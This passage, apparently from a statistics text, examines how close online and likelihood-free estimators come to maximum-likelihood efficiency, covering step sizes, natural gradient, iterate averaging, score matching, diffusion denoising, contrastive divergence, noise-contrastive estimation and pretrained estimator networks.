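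### The size of the step

Suppose we estimate a mean μ from observations with variance σ², and after observation number t we move the estimate a fraction c/t of the way towards it:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (c/t)(x_t − θ_{t−1}).

With c = 1 this is the running average, so after n observations the estimate equals the sample mean exactly. For other values of c, the variance V_t follows the recursion

V_t = (1 − c/t)² V_{t−1} + c²σ²/t².

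Now try V_t = Aσ²/t. The terms of order 1/t cancel, and those of order 1/t² require A(2c − 1) = c². Hence

n V_n → σ² · c²/(2c − 1) = σ² · [1 + (c − 1)²/(2c − 1)].

The second form shows how much a wrong step size increases the variance. A step that is 10% too long or too short adds only about 1%, but a step twice the right length (c = 2) adds a third. If c is ½ or less, no positive A solves the equation. The starting error then shrinks like t^(−c), and the variance no longer falls like 1/t.

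| c | Variance after 10,000 observations, relative to the sample mean | Limit for large n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.8 | grows like √n |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | grows like log n |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

These figures assume that the rule starts at the true mean. With c = 0.25, halving the typical error takes 16 times as many observations.

In other models the rule adds c/t times the score of the new example. Near the truth, the score at θ averages about −I(θ₀)(θ − θ₀), so c·I takes the place of c. The right step size therefore depends on the Fisher information, which depends on how we write the parameter. With c = 1 and a fair coin, using the probability of heads as the parameter gives an information of 4 and a variance 16/7, or about 2.3, times the Cramér–Rao bound. If the parameter is the log-odds, the information is at most ¼ for any coin, so c·I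 is below ½ and the variance shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

### One step size for several parameters

With several parameters, a single c generally cannot suit them all. Toulis and Airoldi (2014), in *Asymptotic and finite-sample properties of estimators based on stochastic gradients*, show that the rule is efficient only if all eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix are equal. Suppose we estimate two normal means, one with information 1 per example and the other with 100. Simply recording one length in decimetres and another in metres can produce this ratio.

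With c = 1, the rule is efficient for the mean with information 1, but its variance for the mean with information 100 is 50 times the Cramér–Rao bound. With c = 0.01, it is efficient for the mean with information 100, but after a million examples it still has 87% of its starting error in the mean with information 1. The excess log loss is lowest at c ≈ 0.55, where it is about 15/n, compared with d/(2n) = 1/n for the MLE.

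Long steps also cause trouble early on. With c = 1 and information 100, the rule multiplies the error by 1 − 100/t at step t, which enlarges the starting error about 5·10²⁸ times by the 49th example. The error then shrinks again, but only because this model is exactly quadratic. In a nonlinear model, the estimate would already have left the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Toulis and Airoldi avoid this growth with an implicit update, which evaluates the score at the new parameter value instead of the old one. The multiplier becomes 1/(1 + 100/t), which is always below 1. This makes the rule stable but not efficient, because the limiting variance stays the same.

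### A matrix step

The remedy is to replace the number c with a matrix C. For any smooth loss with expected Hessian H and gradient covariance G at the minimum θ*, the rule is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − (1/t) C g_t,

where g_t is the gradient of the loss on example t. Near θ*, this gradient is approximately H(θ_{t−1} − θ*) + ξ_t, where the noise ξ_t has mean zero and covariance G. If C = H⁻¹, the error e_t = θ_t − θ* follows

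e_t = (1 − 1/t) e_{t−1} − (1/t) H⁻¹ ξ_t,

so e_n is minus the average of H⁻¹ξ_t over the n examples. This is the same expression as the leading error of the M-estimator computed from all n examples at once, so its covariance is H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n.

No other matrix does better. For a symmetric C, let Σ be the limit of n times the covariance. The recursion for the covariance gives

(CH − ½)Σ + Σ(HC − ½) = CGC,

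where ½ stands for half the identity matrix. Substituting Σ = H⁻¹GH⁻¹ + Δ leaves

(CH − ½)Δ + Δ(HC − ½) = (C − H⁻¹) G (C − H⁻¹).

The right-hand side is positive semidefinite, so Δ is too if the eigenvalues of CH exceed ½. With one parameter, Δ reduces to the (c − 1)²/(2c − 1) of the scalar case.

In a well-specified model, H equals the Fisher information matrix, so the best step is the inverse Fisher information times the score. Since θ₀ is unknown, one evaluates the matrix at the current estimate. Toulis and Airoldi trace this method to David Sakrison's 1965 work.

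### Natural gradient descent

Shun-ichi Amari derived the same rule from geometry. The negative gradient is the direction of steepest descent when distance is the length of the step in the parameters, which depends on their units. Amari instead measured distance by the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, which is about ½ δᵀI(θ)δ for a small step δ. Among small steps with the same divergence, the one that reduces the loss most is proportional to −I(θ)⁻¹g. Amari called I(θ)⁻¹g the natural gradient.

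For the coin, multiplying the score (x − θ)/(θ(1−θ)) by the inverse information θ(1−θ) gives x − θ. The estimate from natural gradient descent with step size 1/t is therefore the fraction of heads so far, which is the MLE. With the log-odds as the parameter, the steps differ slightly but the estimate converges to the same limit. In general, infinitesimal natural gradient steps follow the same path through the space of distributions, however the distributions are parameterized.

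Amari, in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, states that the rule with step 1/t is "Fisher-efficient", meaning asymptotically efficient. Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, gives the argument. Let V_t be the expected outer product of the error with itself. The average gradient pulls the estimate towards the truth, and the noise in the gradient, after multiplication by I⁻¹, has covariance I⁻¹. Hence

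V_{t+1} = V_t − (2/t) V_t + (1/t²) I⁻¹ + smaller terms,

and V_t = I⁻¹/t solves this up to smaller terms, as in the scalar case with c = 1.

In *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Magnus Rattray and David Saad checked the claim for networks with one hidden layer. They used natural gradient descent to train a network with K hidden units on noisy outputs from another network of the same design, with a very large number N of normally distributed inputs. After n = αN examples, the excess log loss approaches K/(2α), which equals d/(2n) because the network has d = KN weights. Ordinary gradient descent does worse, even with the best step size at every moment.

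Natural gradient descent also shortens the plateau, an early phase in which the hidden units all behave alike and the error hardly falls. With K hidden units, the length of the plateau grows like K², compared with K^(8/3) for the ordinary gradient. A network with eight times as many hidden units therefore needs 64 times as many examples to escape, instead of 256 times as many. The plateau disappears here, as Amari had suggested it might, only in the limit of very small steps.

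### Martens's caveats

Rattray and Saad assumed that the Fisher information matrix was known exactly. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that this assumption seriously limits Amari's result. Amari's proof takes the gradient from a single example but computes the Fisher matrix over the full training distribution, which for a neural network usually means a pass through the whole training set at every step. Martens expects the efficiency result will probably fail if one estimates the matrix from small batches instead.

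This depends on how one estimates the matrix. Toulis and Airoldi describe a method by Amari and colleagues that updates an estimate of the matrix with each example, using weights that shrink like 1/t. The estimate converges, and they conclude that the method is asymptotically efficient. This is probably because, as in the scalar formula, the extra variance is proportional to the square of the error in c, so an error that vanishes has no effect in the limit. If the estimate instead gives a fixed weight to recent batches, as is common in practice, neither the error nor the extra variance vanishes. In models with many parameters, the estimate can also be very noisy for a long time.

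Martens adds that the proof assumes a well-specified model. Otherwise the Fisher matrix and the Hessian can differ, and the efficient step uses the inverse Hessian. Suppose we fit the centre of a Laplace distribution with scale 1 to data that are in fact normal. The model's Fisher information is 1, so the rule moves the estimate by 1/t towards each observation, however far away it is. The expected curvature is twice the height of the true density at its median. If the data have standard deviation 1, the curvature is 0.80, and the estimate's variance is 7% higher than that of the sample median. If they have standard deviation 2, the curvature is 0.40, which is below ½, and the variance no longer falls as 1/n.

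Amari's argument also assumes that the iteration converges to the global minimum. Martens points out that one cannot justify this assumption for neural networks, although a good local minimum may serve as a substitute.

The result is also asymptotic. Part of the loss comes from the starting error. This part shrinks faster than the part due to noise but can be far larger at first, and training may stop before the noise matters. Martens argues that the starting error often matters more in practice. Ordinary gradient descent reduces it slowly in directions of low curvature, and natural gradient descent avoids most of this delay. This may be a better reason to use the natural gradient than its efficiency, because a simpler method is also efficient.

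### Averaging the iterates

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, David Ruppert and Boris Polyak independently proposed taking larger steps with the ordinary gradient and averaging the parameter values from all the steps. Averaging requires storing one extra vector and no matrix.

To see why it works, take a constant step γ and write the update near θ* as

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − γ[H(θ_{t−1} − θ*) + ξ_t].

Solve for H(θ_{t−1} − θ*) and average over n steps. The differences between successive iterates telescope, which leaves

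H(θ̄ − θ*) = (θ₀ − θ_n)/(nγ) − average of ξ_t.

If the first term on the right is negligible, θ̄ − θ* is −H⁻¹ times the average noise, as with the optimal matrix step. A larger γ makes the individual iterates noisier but also less correlated with one another, and the two effects cancel in the average.

The step γ must be much larger than 1/n, or the first term is not negligible. If H changes with θ, the step must also be much smaller than 1/√n. The iterates scatter around θ* with a variance proportional to γ, and this scatter shifts their average by an amount proportional to γ. The shift must be small compared with the statistical error, which is of order 1/√n. Steps proportional to t^(−β) with β between ½ and 1 satisfy both conditions. For a quadratic loss H is constant, so even a constant step works.

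In the example of the mean, with steps of t^(−3/4), the last iterate after 10,000 observations has five times the variance of the sample mean. The average of the iterates has a variance within 10% of the sample mean's.

Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that √n(θ̄ − θ*) tends to a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹. The average is therefore asymptotically efficient in a well-specified model trained by log loss, and choosing the steps does not require knowing the curvature. The usual statement assumes that the Hessian is bounded and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is everywhere above some positive constant.

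### How soon the limit applies

Several papers bound the error at finite n, with a leading term that matches the limit. Gadat and Panloup (2017), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Bound of the Ruppert-Polyak Averaging Without Strong Convexity*, prove that

E|θ̄ − θ*|² ≤ tr(H⁻¹GH⁻¹)/n + C·n^(−r), where r is the smaller of β + ½ and 2 − β,

and C here is a constant that depends on the problem. The best choice is β = ¾, which gives r = 5/4. The correction is then smaller than the leading term by a factor proportional to n^(−1/4), so it takes 10,000 times as much data to make it ten times less important. They also drop strong convexity, which covers logistic regression and the estimation of a median, but they still require a single point where the gradient is zero.

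*Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (2024) uses a constant step γ of about 1/√n. It combines the averages from steps γ and 2γ as 2θ̄(γ) − θ̄(2γ) to remove the shift proportional to γ. The root mean squared error is then at most √(tr(H⁻¹GH⁻¹)/n) plus a term of order n^(−3/4). Squaring this bound gives a correction of order n^(−5/4), the same as Gadat and Panloup's, although the paper presents its correction as faster. The theorem uses 2n examples but averages over only the second half. An efficient estimator using all 2n would have half the leading term in mean squared error, so the relative efficiency here is 50%.

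The starting error can delay the limit much longer than the correction does. In the earlier example of two normal means with information 1 and 100, suppose the iterates are averaged with a constant step of 0.01. If the mean with information 1 starts ten noise standard deviations from the truth, the starting error adds about 500,000/n² to the excess loss after n examples and the noise adds 1/n, so the starting error is the larger term until about 500,000 examples.

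Frostig, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass*, give an algorithm that reduces this problem. It reads the data once and uses about as much memory as one example. Its error matches that of the M-estimator computed from all the data, including the constants, and the effect of its starting error shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

### Carrying a normal posterior

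A learner can also track how uncertain each parameter is. The Kalman filter estimates the changing state of a system from noisy measurements by updating a normal distribution over that state. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) applies the filter's nonlinear version to a model's parameters, treating them as a state that never changes. After each example, the filter adds that example's information to the inverse of its covariance matrix P, then moves the parameters by P times the score.

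Ollivier proves that an extended Kalman filter estimating a fixed parameter is identical at every step to natural gradient descent with step size 1/(t+1), provided the descent estimates the Fisher matrix by a running average with the same weights. The result holds when the distribution of the outputs belongs to an exponential family, which includes normal outputs with known variance and the class probabilities of a classifier. The filter's starting covariance acts as a Bayesian prior. For linear regression with normal noise, the filter gives the exact posterior, so processing the examples one at a time loses no information at any sample size n.

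Steps longer than 1/t correspond to a filter that gives older examples less weight. With a constant step η, each new example multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 1 − η. When estimating a mean with η = 0.01, the variance levels off at σ²·η/(2 − η), the same as for an average of 199 observations, no matter how many examples are used. Ollivier notes that steps of 1/t are often too slow far from the optimum, where early examples give misleading information about the curvature.

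Manfred Opper proposed a closely related Bayesian rule in 1996. It also maintains a normal approximation to the posterior, with a mean and a covariance matrix. For each new example:

1. Multiply the approximation by the likelihood of the example, which gives a distribution that is no longer normal.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of that distribution.
3. Replace it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, and discard the example.

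The Kalman filter uses the slope of the model at the current estimate, whereas Opper's rule averages the likelihood over all plausible parameter values. As data accumulate, the approximate posterior narrows until each log-likelihood is nearly quadratic across it. Its covariance then tends to I⁻¹/n, the updates become natural gradient steps, and the excess loss approaches d/(2n). Opper concluded that for smooth, well-specified stochastic rules, learning one example at a time is asymptotically as good as the best batch method. Averaging also lets the rule handle distributions that jump as the parameters change, such as a noise-free yes-or-no classifier, but its error in those cases is typically twice that of the best batch method.

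Both rules store a covariance matrix, which takes about 500,000 numbers for a model with 1,000 parameters and about 500 billion for a model with a million. Large models therefore need approximations, which affect efficiency in the same way as any other inexact matrix step.

### How far deep networks are from these conditions

The guarantees assume that the loss has a single minimum with a positive definite Hessian, that every example is a fresh draw from the same distribution, and that the steps shrink at a suitable rate or the rule averages its iterates. Training a deep network violates all of these assumptions to some extent.

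A network has many equivalent minima, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves its function unchanged. The Hessian H is also singular or nearly so, which means H⁻¹ does not exist or is enormous. If the curvature in one direction is a millionth of the largest curvature, plain gradient descent with a stable step size needs about a million steps to make substantial progress in that direction. The starting error in that direction may never become small during training.

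The assumption that every example is new fits large language models better than networks that pass over the same data many times, because language models are often trained on most of their text only about once. When a network reuses a finite set of examples, Toulis and Airoldi explain, stochastic gradient descent estimates the MLE on that set instead of the true parameter, and its noise adds to the MLE's own error.

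Common optimisers also use steps other than c/t. AdaGrad divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its squared past gradients, so the steps shrink like 1/√t. Toulis and Airoldi find that the variance of its estimates also shrinks like 1/√t. For a normal mean with σ = 1 and a base step of 1, the variance after 10,000 observations is about 0.005, 50 times that of the sample mean. AdaGrad's advantage is that this rate does not depend on the base step, whereas the c/t rule fails when c is too small. *Stochastic gradient descent methods for estimation with large data sets* (2015) describes the inefficiency of AdaGrad and the related RMSProp as often unnoticed, and names averaging the iterates as an exception.

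Averaging is common in deep learning, but usually in a different form. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Lakshmanan, 2026) describes exponential moving averages, which favour recent iterates, and stochastic weight averaging, which averages selected points late in training. People use them mainly to stabilise training and improve performance on new data. Martens reports that the exponential form typically works much better than the plain average because it quickly drops the poor early iterates. With a fixed decay rate and a constant step, however, its variance levels off instead of falling like 1/n.

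## Training objectives that replace the likelihood, and trained estimators

Maximum likelihood and its stochastic versions need log f(x; θ) or its derivative in θ, and many generative models provide neither. An energy-based model assigns each x a number g(x; θ), often the output of a neural network, and sets

f(x; θ) = exp(g(x; θ)) / Z(θ).

The normalising constant Z(θ) sums exp(g) over every possible x, which means about 10²³⁶ terms for black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels. The score is no easier to compute, because it is the derivative of g with respect to θ minus the average of that derivative over the model's distribution, and that average also covers every x.

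Several training objectives avoid computing the normalizing constant Z. Under suitable conditions, their estimates still converge to the true parameter, but they can have higher variance than maximum likelihood estimates. Relative efficiency measures how much more data they need to reach the same variance.

### Score matching

Aapo Hyvärinen proposed score matching in 2005. It fits the slope of the log-density in x, ∂ₓ log f, and since Z does not depend on x, this slope does not involve Z. Machine-learning papers call the slope "the score", but here the score remains the derivative in θ, and ∂ₓ log f is the data gradient. If p is the true density, the objective is

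½ E[(∂ₓ log f(x; θ) − ∂ₓ log p(x))²], with x drawn from p.

The unknown p drops out through integration by parts. The cross term is −∫ (∂ₓ log f)(∂ₓ p) dx, which equals E[∂ₓ² log f] if p vanishes fast enough at infinity. Up to a constant, the objective is therefore

E[½(∂ₓ log f)² + ∂ₓ² log f],

and one can replace this expectation with an average over the data.

For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the minimisers are the sample mean and the divide-by-n variance, exactly as in maximum likelihood. Most models lose something. If s is the score, the gradient of the objective in θ is, at the true parameter,

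u = ∂ₓ² s + (∂ₓ log f)(∂ₓ s),

and its expected Hessian is E[(∂ₓ s)²]. By the general formula for M-estimators, the relative efficiency is

E[(∂ₓ s)²]² / (E[s²] · E[u²]).

For the density proportional to exp(−θx⁴), score matching has an efficiency of 69%. Its efficiency reaches 100% only when u, the derivative of the score-matching loss with respect to θ, is a multiple of s, the derivative of the log-likelihood. Nagai and Yano (2026), in *The geometry of Stein's method of moments*, prove the corresponding condition for several parameters. When the condition fails, they construct another estimator that has a smaller variance and also avoids the normalizing constant Z.

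### Two separated clusters

The loss can be far greater than 31%. Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, trace it to bottlenecks, meaning regions of low probability that separate regions of high probability. They measure a bottleneck by the Poincaré constant, the smallest C for which

Var(h) ≤ C · E|∇h|² for every smooth function h.

A function h that is 0 in one cluster, 1 in the other, and changes only in between has a large variance, but its gradient is zero at nearly all the data, so C must be very large. Setting h = s gives I ≤ C · E[(∂ₓ s)²]. When C is small, the curvature of the score-matching objective therefore cannot be much smaller than the Fisher information.

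For exponential families with density proportional to exp(θ·F(x)), Koehler and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue of score matching's limiting covariance is at most 2C²v²B. Here v is the largest eigenvalue for the MLE, and B depends on the size of θ and on how steep and curved F is. This result guarantees that score matching is accurate when the MLE is accurate, C is small and F is smooth, but it does not put score matching within a fixed factor of the Cramér–Rao bound, because it depends on v² rather than v.

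Their example of a bottleneck is the density proportional to exp(−(x−a)²(x+a)²/(8a²)), which looks like two normal clusters with variance 1 centred on −a and a. They add a parameter that multiplies a smoothed step function at zero and so controls how much probability lies on each side. For some weighted combination of the parameters, the variance of the score matching estimate is at least c·e^(a²/8) times that of the MLE, where c is a positive constant. The exponential factor arises because the density at the midpoint is e^(−a²/8) times its peak. Increasing a from 4 to 8 multiplies this lower bound by about 400.

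The data gradient hardly depends on the share of the data in each cluster. If a fraction w of the data belongs to the right-hand cluster, then near that cluster log f is approximately log w plus a normal log-density, and differentiating with respect to x removes log w. Only the few observations between the clusters carry information about w.

The efficiency formula can be evaluated exactly for an equal mixture of N(−a, 1) and N(a, 1) with only the weight w unknown. The score is 2 tanh(ax), about ±2 inside the clusters, so the MLE roughly counts the observations on each side. Score matching needs about 9 times as much data as the MLE when the centres are 4 standard deviations apart, 140 times as much at 6, and 5,500 times as much at 8. *Approximation Families and the Statistical Efficiency of Denoising Score Matching* (Miyatake, 2026) reports a general result for such mixtures by Lütke Schwienhorst,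 Klein and Lederer, that the variance of the score matching estimator grows exponentially with the squared separation.

A bottleneck has this effect only if the model has a parameter that moves probability across it. When Koehler and colleagues removed the step function and fitted the model to 100,000 samples, score matching did about as well as the MLE. They also trained a network with 2,048 hidden units to match the data gradient of a mixture of two distant normal distributions. The network learned the shape of each cluster almost perfectly but got the clusters' shares of the probability wrong. So a model can have a nearly minimal score-matching loss but a large excess log loss.

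Score matching can also fail without a bottleneck. Koehler and colleagues find that if the log-density contains a term θ₁ sin(ωx), the score matching error in θ₁ grows with the frequency ω, while the MLE stays accurate.

### Denoising at every noise level

Diffusion models generate data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. In the version that Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning*, analyse, an example X₀ becomes

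X_t = e^(−t) X₀ + √(1 − e^(−2t)) Z,

where Z is standard normal noise. Let f_t(x; θ) be the density that the model implies for X_t. The denoising objective for one example is

R(θ) = ∫₀ᵀ E[ |∇ log f_t(X_t; θ)|² + 2 ∇ log f_t(X_t; θ) · Z/√(1 − e^(−2t)) ] dt.

Completing the square turns this into a regression in which the data gradient predicts −Z/√(1 − e^(−2t)), a rescaled version of the added noise.

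Score matching at one noise level can be very inefficient, but the integral over all levels is almost exactly the log loss:

−log f(x₀; θ) = R(θ) + constant + KL(X_T given x₀, f_T).

The last term is the KL divergence from the distribution of X_T given x₀ to the model's density at time T. Both distributions approach the standard normal as T grows. Chewi and colleagues bound the divergence by (|x₀|² + E|x|²)/(e^(2T) − 1), where the expectation is under the model.

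Maximum likelihood resolves differences of order 1/n in the average log loss, so the leftover term has to be smaller than that. The theorem therefore requires that the terminal time T satisfy T − ½ log n → ∞. With a million one-dimensional examples of mean 0 and variance 1, the bound on the leftover term averages about 2·10⁻⁶ at T = 7, which is above 1/n, and 4·10⁻⁹ at T = 10, which is far below it. When T satisfies this condition, √n times the error of the denoising estimator tends to N(0, I⁻¹), so the estimator is asymptotically efficient. The theorem also assumes that the estimator is consistent, that the model's second moments are bounded near the truth, and that the usual conditions for the MLE hold.

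Noise removes the bottleneck by bringing the clusters together. In the mixture example, the centres move from ±a to ±a·e^(−t) while the variances remain 1. At t = log 4, centres that started at ±4 are at ±1, and the data gradient where the clusters overlap depends strongly on w. Score matching at this noise level alone, with one noisy copy of each example, has about 3 times the variance of the MLE on clean data, compared with 5,500 times without noise. Combining all noise levels recovers the remaining efficiency.

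The theorem describes an idealised estimator that averages exactly over the noise, weights every noise level as the identity requires, and computes ∇ log f_t from the parametric model. For an energy-based model, this gradient involves another intractable integral. Practical diffusion models avoid this integral by using a network to output the gradient directly, but the network's outputs at different noise levels need not correspond to a single density, and when they don't, the identity does not apply.

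Noise does not help with every kind of model. Miyatake fits the data gradient of one-dimensional data with polynomials of increasing degree N. For every non-normal distribution whose density stays within constant factors of the standard normal, the variance of score matching grows at least roughly as fast as 4^N along some sequence of degrees. Averaging over the noise reduces the variance, but exponential growth remains at low noise levels. Miyatake also proves a lower bound with the same kind of growth for any estimator of the best-fitting polynomial, so the difficulty comes from the polynomials, not score matching.

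### Contrastive divergence

Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, keeps the log loss and approximates its gradient. For a density proportional to exp(θ·F(x)), the score is F(x) − E_θ[F]. The algorithm estimates the second term with a Markov chain, a sequence of random moves that leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Common chains use only ratios of densities, so Z cancels. For each example x:

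1. Start the chain at x and run it for m steps, which gives a simulated observation x̃.
2. Add η(F(x) − F(x̃)) to θ, where η is the step size.

The chain still depends on its starting point after m steps, so the gradient is biased. An earlier analysis showed only that the error shrinks like n^(−1/3). Glaser, Huang and Gretton (2025) prove a rate of n^(−1/2) in *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* when the algorithm uses each example once. If one also averages the iterates and lets m grow like log n, the mean squared error is asymptotically at most 4 times the Cramér–Rao bound, so the relative efficiency is at least 25%.

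The true factor is probably 2. If the chain runs long enough for x̃ to be an independent draw from the model, the gradient noise has covariance 2I instead of I, and the average of the iterates has covariance 2I⁻¹/n. A factor of 4 results from adding the standard deviations of the noise from the data and from x̃ instead of their variances. By the same argument, running k chains per example would reduce the factor to 1 + 1/k.

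The number of steps needed depends on a number α below 1, which bounds how much of a deviation in F (or in products of its components) survives one step of the chain. With step sizes proportional to t^(−3/4) and a million examples, the theorem requires at least 17 steps when α = 0.9 and about 1,700 when α = 0.999. Separated clusters push α towards 1 because the chain rarely crosses between them. Contrastive divergence therefore needs more computation when clusters are separated, whereas score matching needs more data. In practice, people often run much shorter chains, which the theorem does not cover.

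Glaser and colleagues assume an exponential family whose parameter lies in a bounded set. When the algorithm reuses its data, they prove a rate of √(log n / n), slightly slower than 1/√n, but they do not prove a constant close to the Cramér–Rao bound.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Michael Gutmann and Hyvärinen turned the problem into classification in 2010. Mix the n examples with νn samples from a known noise density q, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's log-odds in favour of "data" are

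g(x; θ) − c − log(ν q(x)),

where c stands in for log Z and is one more parameter to fit. Maximum likelihood cannot treat c as free, because lowering it would raise the likelihood without limit. A classifier can, because a c that is too low makes it mistake noise for data.

Let r(x) = νq/(f + νq) be the probability of "noise" that a perfect classifier assigns to x. For one parameter besides c, the limiting covariance in *Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models* (2026) reduces to

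n · variance → 1 / E[r(x)(s − s̄)²],

where s̄ is the average score with weights r. Observations that are easy to recognise as data have a small r and contribute little. As ν grows, r tends to 1 and the variance tends to the Cramér–Rao bound. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, the variance is 1 + 1/ν times the bound, as *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) recounts. One noise sample per example then costs a factor of 2, and ten cost a factor of 1.1. For conditional models with many possible labels, *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) likewise shows that the efficiency approaches 100% as the number of noise samples grows.

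The noise has to cover the data but need not resemble them closely. Suppose the data are the two clusters 8 standard deviations apart, and the noise is normal with the same overall mean and variance. With one noise sample per example, the method needs about 3.0 times as much data as the MLE to estimate w, and with ten it needs 1.2 times as much. In high dimensions it is much harder to find a simple q that overlaps with the data, and without that overlap r is close to zero for most examples.

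### Networks that output the estimate

One can train a network to be the estimator instead of minimising an objective on each new data set. For each training task, one draws a parameter from a prior, simulates a data set with it, and trains the network to recover the parameter from the data set. After many such tasks, the network maps a new data set to an estimate in a single pass. This method requires only the ability to simulate from the model.

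The best possible output under squared error is the posterior mean. In a regular model with a smooth prior, the posterior mean is asymptotically efficient, so a network that approximates it with an error well below 1/√n is also asymptotically efficient.

Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, prove that this is feasible with a network that imitates a classical algorithm. The network encodes each observation, averages the encodings to form a first estimate, then processes the observations again to correct that estimate. With suitable weights, one correction can reproduce the one-step update that turns a rough estimate into an asymptotically efficient one. The required network size and number of simulated data sets grow at most polynomially with n. If the log-density is analytic, meaning that it can be represented by power series, the number of data sets need only grow slightly faster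 than n.

In a test on logistic regression with five coefficients and 250 observations, the network's mean squared error was about 32% lower than that of the MLE. This is consistent with the Cramér–Rao bound because the error is averaged over the same prior that generated the training tasks. The van Trees inequality allows such a gain because the prior adds information. The gain shrinks as the number of observations n grows, while the network's approximation error shrinks more slowly than 1/n. In tests with up to 8,000 observations, even the largest network, with 100,000 weights, eventually did worse than the MLE.

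### Semiparametric efficiency

We often want to estimate one or two numbers but have no parametric model for the rest. A semiparametric model combines a finite-dimensional parameter of interest β with unknown functions. For example, β could be the average treatment effect, which is the mean change in an outcome if everyone in a population switched from control to treatment. Estimating it from observational data involves two unknown functions, one describing how the outcome depends on people's characteristics and the other describing who tends to receive the treatment.

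The Cramér–Rao bound extends to such models. Estimating β in the full model is at least as hard as estimating it within any smooth one-parameter family that lies inside the model and passes through the true distribution, so each such family's bound also applies to the full model. The semiparametric efficiency bound is the largest of these bounds. A regular estimator is semiparametrically efficient if its limiting variance equals this bound.

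Suppose β is the mean of an otherwise unknown distribution with finite variance. Within a family whose score is h, the mean changes at the rate Cov(x, h), so the bound for one example is Cov(x, h)²/Var(h). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most Var(x), with equality when h is proportional to x − β. The sample mean has variance Var(x)/n, so it is semiparametrically efficient. For Laplace data the median has half this variance, but it estimates the mean only because the distribution is symmetric.

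An efficient estimator has the expansion β̂ − β ≈ (1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ), where ψ is the efficient influence function. For the mean, ψ is x − β, and in a regular parametric model with one parameter it is s/I, the score divided by the Fisher information. In classical methods, a statistician derives ψ by hand for each quantity of interest and estimates the unknown functions in it again for each data set.

Yan, Zhu and colleagues avoid both steps in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026). Their Transformer takes a data set and a query specifying the quantity to estimate, such as the average treatment effect or the effect on a given quantile, and returns an estimate and a variance. They pretrain it on simulated data sets, with the true value of the quantity as the only label.

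Their theory describes each simulated population by K coefficients of its log-density. As the sample size N grows, K must grow too, but more slowly than N^(1/3). The log-density must also be very smooth, with more than 15 derivatives when there are ten continuous variables. Under these conditions, the posterior mean is efficient for every query, and so is a large enough Transformer with enough pretraining data.

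The guarantee holds for all but a vanishing share of the populations that the evaluation distribution produces. Classical theory asks for more, namely efficiency at one fixed population, and this raises the sufficient conditions enormously:

| | Nearly all populations | One fixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | order K², times logarithms | exp(O(K² log N)) |
| Simulated data sets | more than order K², times logarithms | exp(CK² log N) |
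| Optimisation error | any amount that tends to zero | order N^(−K/2) |

The pretraining loss is an average over simulated populations. N observations can barely distinguish populations whose coefficients differ by less than about 1/√N, so with K coefficients, the populations that resemble a given one make up roughly N^(−K/2) of the prior, or about 3 in 100 million when N = 1,000 and K = 5. A network could be badly wrong on all of them without noticeably raising its average loss. Yan and colleagues also prove that a guarantee covering every network with a nearly minimal loss requires exponentially many data sets. The network that training finds may do better than this worst case.

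The logarithmic factors in the first column can also be large. For one-dimensional data, the number of data sets includes a factor of (log N)⁹, which is about 36 million at N = 1,000. The theorem therefore describes how requirements grow, but it can't be used to estimate how much pretraining a real application needs.

In simulations with 100 data sets per setting, the Transformer had the smallest error for the average treatment effect at every sample size, and its 95% confidence intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time. Each data set took about 0.02 seconds to process. Each data set also came from a new population, so the simulations test the guarantee that holds on average over populations, not the one for a fixed population.

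A harder test used the characteristics of 747 children from a trial of early support for premature infants, with simulated outcomes unlike those in pretraining. The Transformer's mean absolute error was 0.055. The next best method, another pretrained network called CausalPFN, had an error of 0.069. Augmented inverse-probability weighting, a classical estimator that is asymptotically efficient under suitable conditions, had an error of 0.094.

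Two efficient estimators have the same limiting variance, so efficiency cannot explain why one outperforms the other. Yan and colleagues conjecture that the classical methods estimate the unknown functions poorly in small samples, while the Transformer gets prior information about those functions from the simulated populations.

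## When parameters grow in number with the data

The large-sample theory of maximum likelihood keeps the number of parameters fixed as the data grow, but in many problems the number of parameters grows too. For example, a laboratory that measures each new specimen twice adds one unknown, the specimen's true value, for every two measurements. Neyman and Scott (1948), in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*, showed that maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong answer.

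### Two measurements for every new parameter

Suppose all measurements are normal with the same unknown variance σ², and the two in pair i share an unknown mean αᵢ. Neyman and Scott call σ² a structural parameter, because it affects every observation, and the αᵢ incidental parameters, because each affects only a few. The MLE of αᵢ is the average of the pair. If the two measurements differ by D, each lies D/2 from their average, so their average squared deviation is D²/4. Since D has mean 0 and variance 2σ², D²/4 has mean σ²/2. The MLE of σ² is the average of D²/4 over all pairs, so it converges to half the true variance.

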